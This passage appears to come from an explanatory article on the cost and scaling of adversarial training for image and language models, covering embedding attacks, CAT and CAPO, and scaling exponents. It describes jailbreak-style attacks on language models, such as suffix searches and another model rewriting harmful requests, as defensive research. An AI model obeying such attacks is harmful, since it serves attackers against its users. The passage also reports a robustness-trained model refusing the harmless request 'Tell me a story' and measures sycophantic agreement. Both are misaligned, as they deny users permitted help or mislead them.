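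With perturbations of up to 16/255, which are large enough for people to notice, the attack that makes the model output a chosen sentence succeeded 65% of the time against LLaVA with a FARE encoder and 3.3% of the time against the most heavily trained LLaVA. This measure overstates the robustness of a model that makes little use of the picture, since any output except the chosen sentence counts as a successful defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the attack succeeded less often with a TeCoA encoder (26.7%) than with FARE, although LLaVA's captions are worst with TeCoA.

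### Why attacks on text take more passes

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value by one level and check whether the loss increases. Text has no equivalent small step, because an attacker can only replace one token with another. An attacker who adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 to a prompt has about $10^{47}$ combinations to choose from.

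Gradients still help, but they only roughly indicate which replacements would work. The attack therefore has to try many candidates, each with its own forward pass, keep the best and repeat. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2, an earlier training method built on such a search. PGD-10 on an image takes ten forward and ten backward passes.

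### Attacking the embeddings instead

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so Xhonneux and colleagues attack them instead of the tokens. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the model receives

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad \text{with } \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

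and PGD finds the perturbations just as it does for pixels. Their training data pair harmful requests with a refusal and with a harmful answer. The attack makes the harmful answer more likely, and the weight update then makes it less likely and the refusal more likely. One version of the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. Another, CAPO, penalises drifting too far from the original model.

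The paper claims 299 times less compute than R2D2. That figure compares whole training runs, and part of it comes from CAPO's fewer and smaller updates. For a single adversarial example, the saving is 2,570 passes against 20, or about 128 times. (The paper's total for CAT, 234,000 passes, seems too low. With 780 updates, 64 examples per update and 20 attack passes per example, the attacks alone come to about a million.)

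A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real token, so a user couldn't enter it as text. The method is therefore useful only if resistance to these attacks carries over to real text. It largely did on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT raised every model's average robustness to three text attacks. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 40% for R2D2.

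These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so although Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack, its true failure rate could still be around 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under token attacks, but their p-value implies that they computed it from just four models.

Training language models for robustness also makes them less useful, and the usual tests can miss this. R2D2's model refused the request "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands. It complied when asked politely, even when the request was harmful. Standard knowledge tests didn't reveal the problem because they leave out the formatting that puts a model into its chat mode. In an image classifier, a similar loss of usefulness would immediately show up as lower clean accuracy.

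Ten attack steps still make training about ten times slower, so Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single step the size of the full perturbation budget, as in fast adversarial training. The model was about as robust, but the trade-off between robustness and usefulness was slightly worse.

Another option is to perturb the activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers. The layers below the perturbed one then need to run only once per attack, since their output stays the same from step to step. Casper and colleagues introduced a version of this, latent adversarial training, in 2024.

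Some training still uses token attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes them as computationally expensive, but according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a method called MixAT adds some of them to embedding attacks in about the same running time. The same paper describes a result by Fu and colleagues that training on added text of one length can protect against attacks whose length grows with the square of that length. Training could then use short token attacks, which take less computation to find.

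### Larger models need fewer examples but more compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how the cost of adversarial training changes with model size. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. In each round, they attacked 200 examples with a gradient-guided token search and added them to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool. Most attacked examples in later rounds therefore came from earlier rounds, which saves compute. Image researchers gave up reusing attacks this way because stored attacks become less effective as the model changes.

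On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round uses more. Without adversarial training, larger models were not always harder to attack. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

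In October 2026, Canale published exponents for this trade-off, from the reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' data mentioned earlier. He registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any results. The quantity he measures is the compute $B$ spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until attack success falls to 10% or less and is still there at the next check. Accuracy on clean text must also stay within two points of its starting value. He then fits

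$$B = a N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The last column shows what each exponent means for a model ten times as large.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Compute for a model 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Is this film review positive? | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Do two passwords match? | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
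| Which of two words is longer? | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

An exponent between 0 and 1 means that protecting a larger model takes more compute, but the compute grows more slowly than the model's size. The Pythia models were all pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pre-training compute grows in proportion to $N$. On the spam task, adversarial training therefore shrinks as a share of pre-training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Canale draws no conclusion for the word-length task, because a stricter interval that allows for multiple comparisons extends to 0.93 and his rule requires it to stay below 0.9.

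The number of training examples required on the spam task falls as $N^{-0.42}$, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.31 for the exponent. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a model ten times as large needs about 60% fewer examples.

The exponents may be too low. To spend similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest one for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, strengthening the attacks during training in every case. The small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated their cost. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, so even its sign is uncertain. The study also doesn't independently confirm Howe and colleagues' finding, since it uses their data.

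Howe and colleagues also trained models against randomly chosen tokens, a much weaker attack that saves compute because it uses no gradients. No checkpoint of any size reduced the gradient-guided attack's success rate to the 10% target, and the lowest rate on each task was between 15% and 35%. Kurakin and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet with one-step attacks. AdvXL could use weak attacks for most of its training because it finished with stronger ones.

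### A small addition instead of a multiplier

On ImageNet, researchers usually attack every image in every epoch, which multiplies the compute needed for most or all of the run. Training with feature denoising for 110 epochs required about 141 million attacks. Howe and colleagues' procedure took at most 12,000 for the smallest Pythia model in Canale's study and 1,000 for the largest. Each attack on text takes far more compute, but the attacks come after a very large pre-training run that needs none. Using PGD-3 throughout training multiplies total compute by 3 or 4, compared with 1.003 for an increase of 0.3%.

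Like the language-model work, FARE adversarially trains a model that has already been pre-trained, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's pre-training. ΔCLIP is more like adversarial training on ImageNet, because generating attacks during pre-training multiplies the compute required.

The low percentages for language models depend on simple tasks, though. A spam filter has two possible answers, and an attacker has to make it give the wrong one, whereas a chatbot can respond to a harmful request in countless ways, and someone has to judge which are dangerous. Howe and colleagues tested attacks on one such open-ended task, using Qwen2.5 models that had already had safety training, but they did no adversarial training of their own on those models. Classifiers still matter because companies use them as content filters.

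The attacks were also narrow. They added a short string to the end of the text, and Canale's exponents come from tests with the same type of attack used in training. Howe and colleagues found that robustness carried over to a different search method. When they inserted the string nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. None of these tests covered attempts to persuade a model over a long conversation.

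An attacker can also respond to better training by searching for longer. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for defence, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by less than doubling its own. Attacks on larger models needed more compute at a given level of defence, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but only if that trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

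The exponents don't apply to other kinds of safety training either. Canale also measured how much fine-tuning it takes to correct other faults in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for choosing false answers and 0.89 for agreeing with whatever the user believes, though the second estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

These studies all added adversarial training to a finished language model. None used attacks throughout pre-training, as ΔCLIP did. Token searches would take too much compute to be practical there, but a one-step embedding attack on every batch would roughly double the compute for pre-training, by the K + 1 rule.
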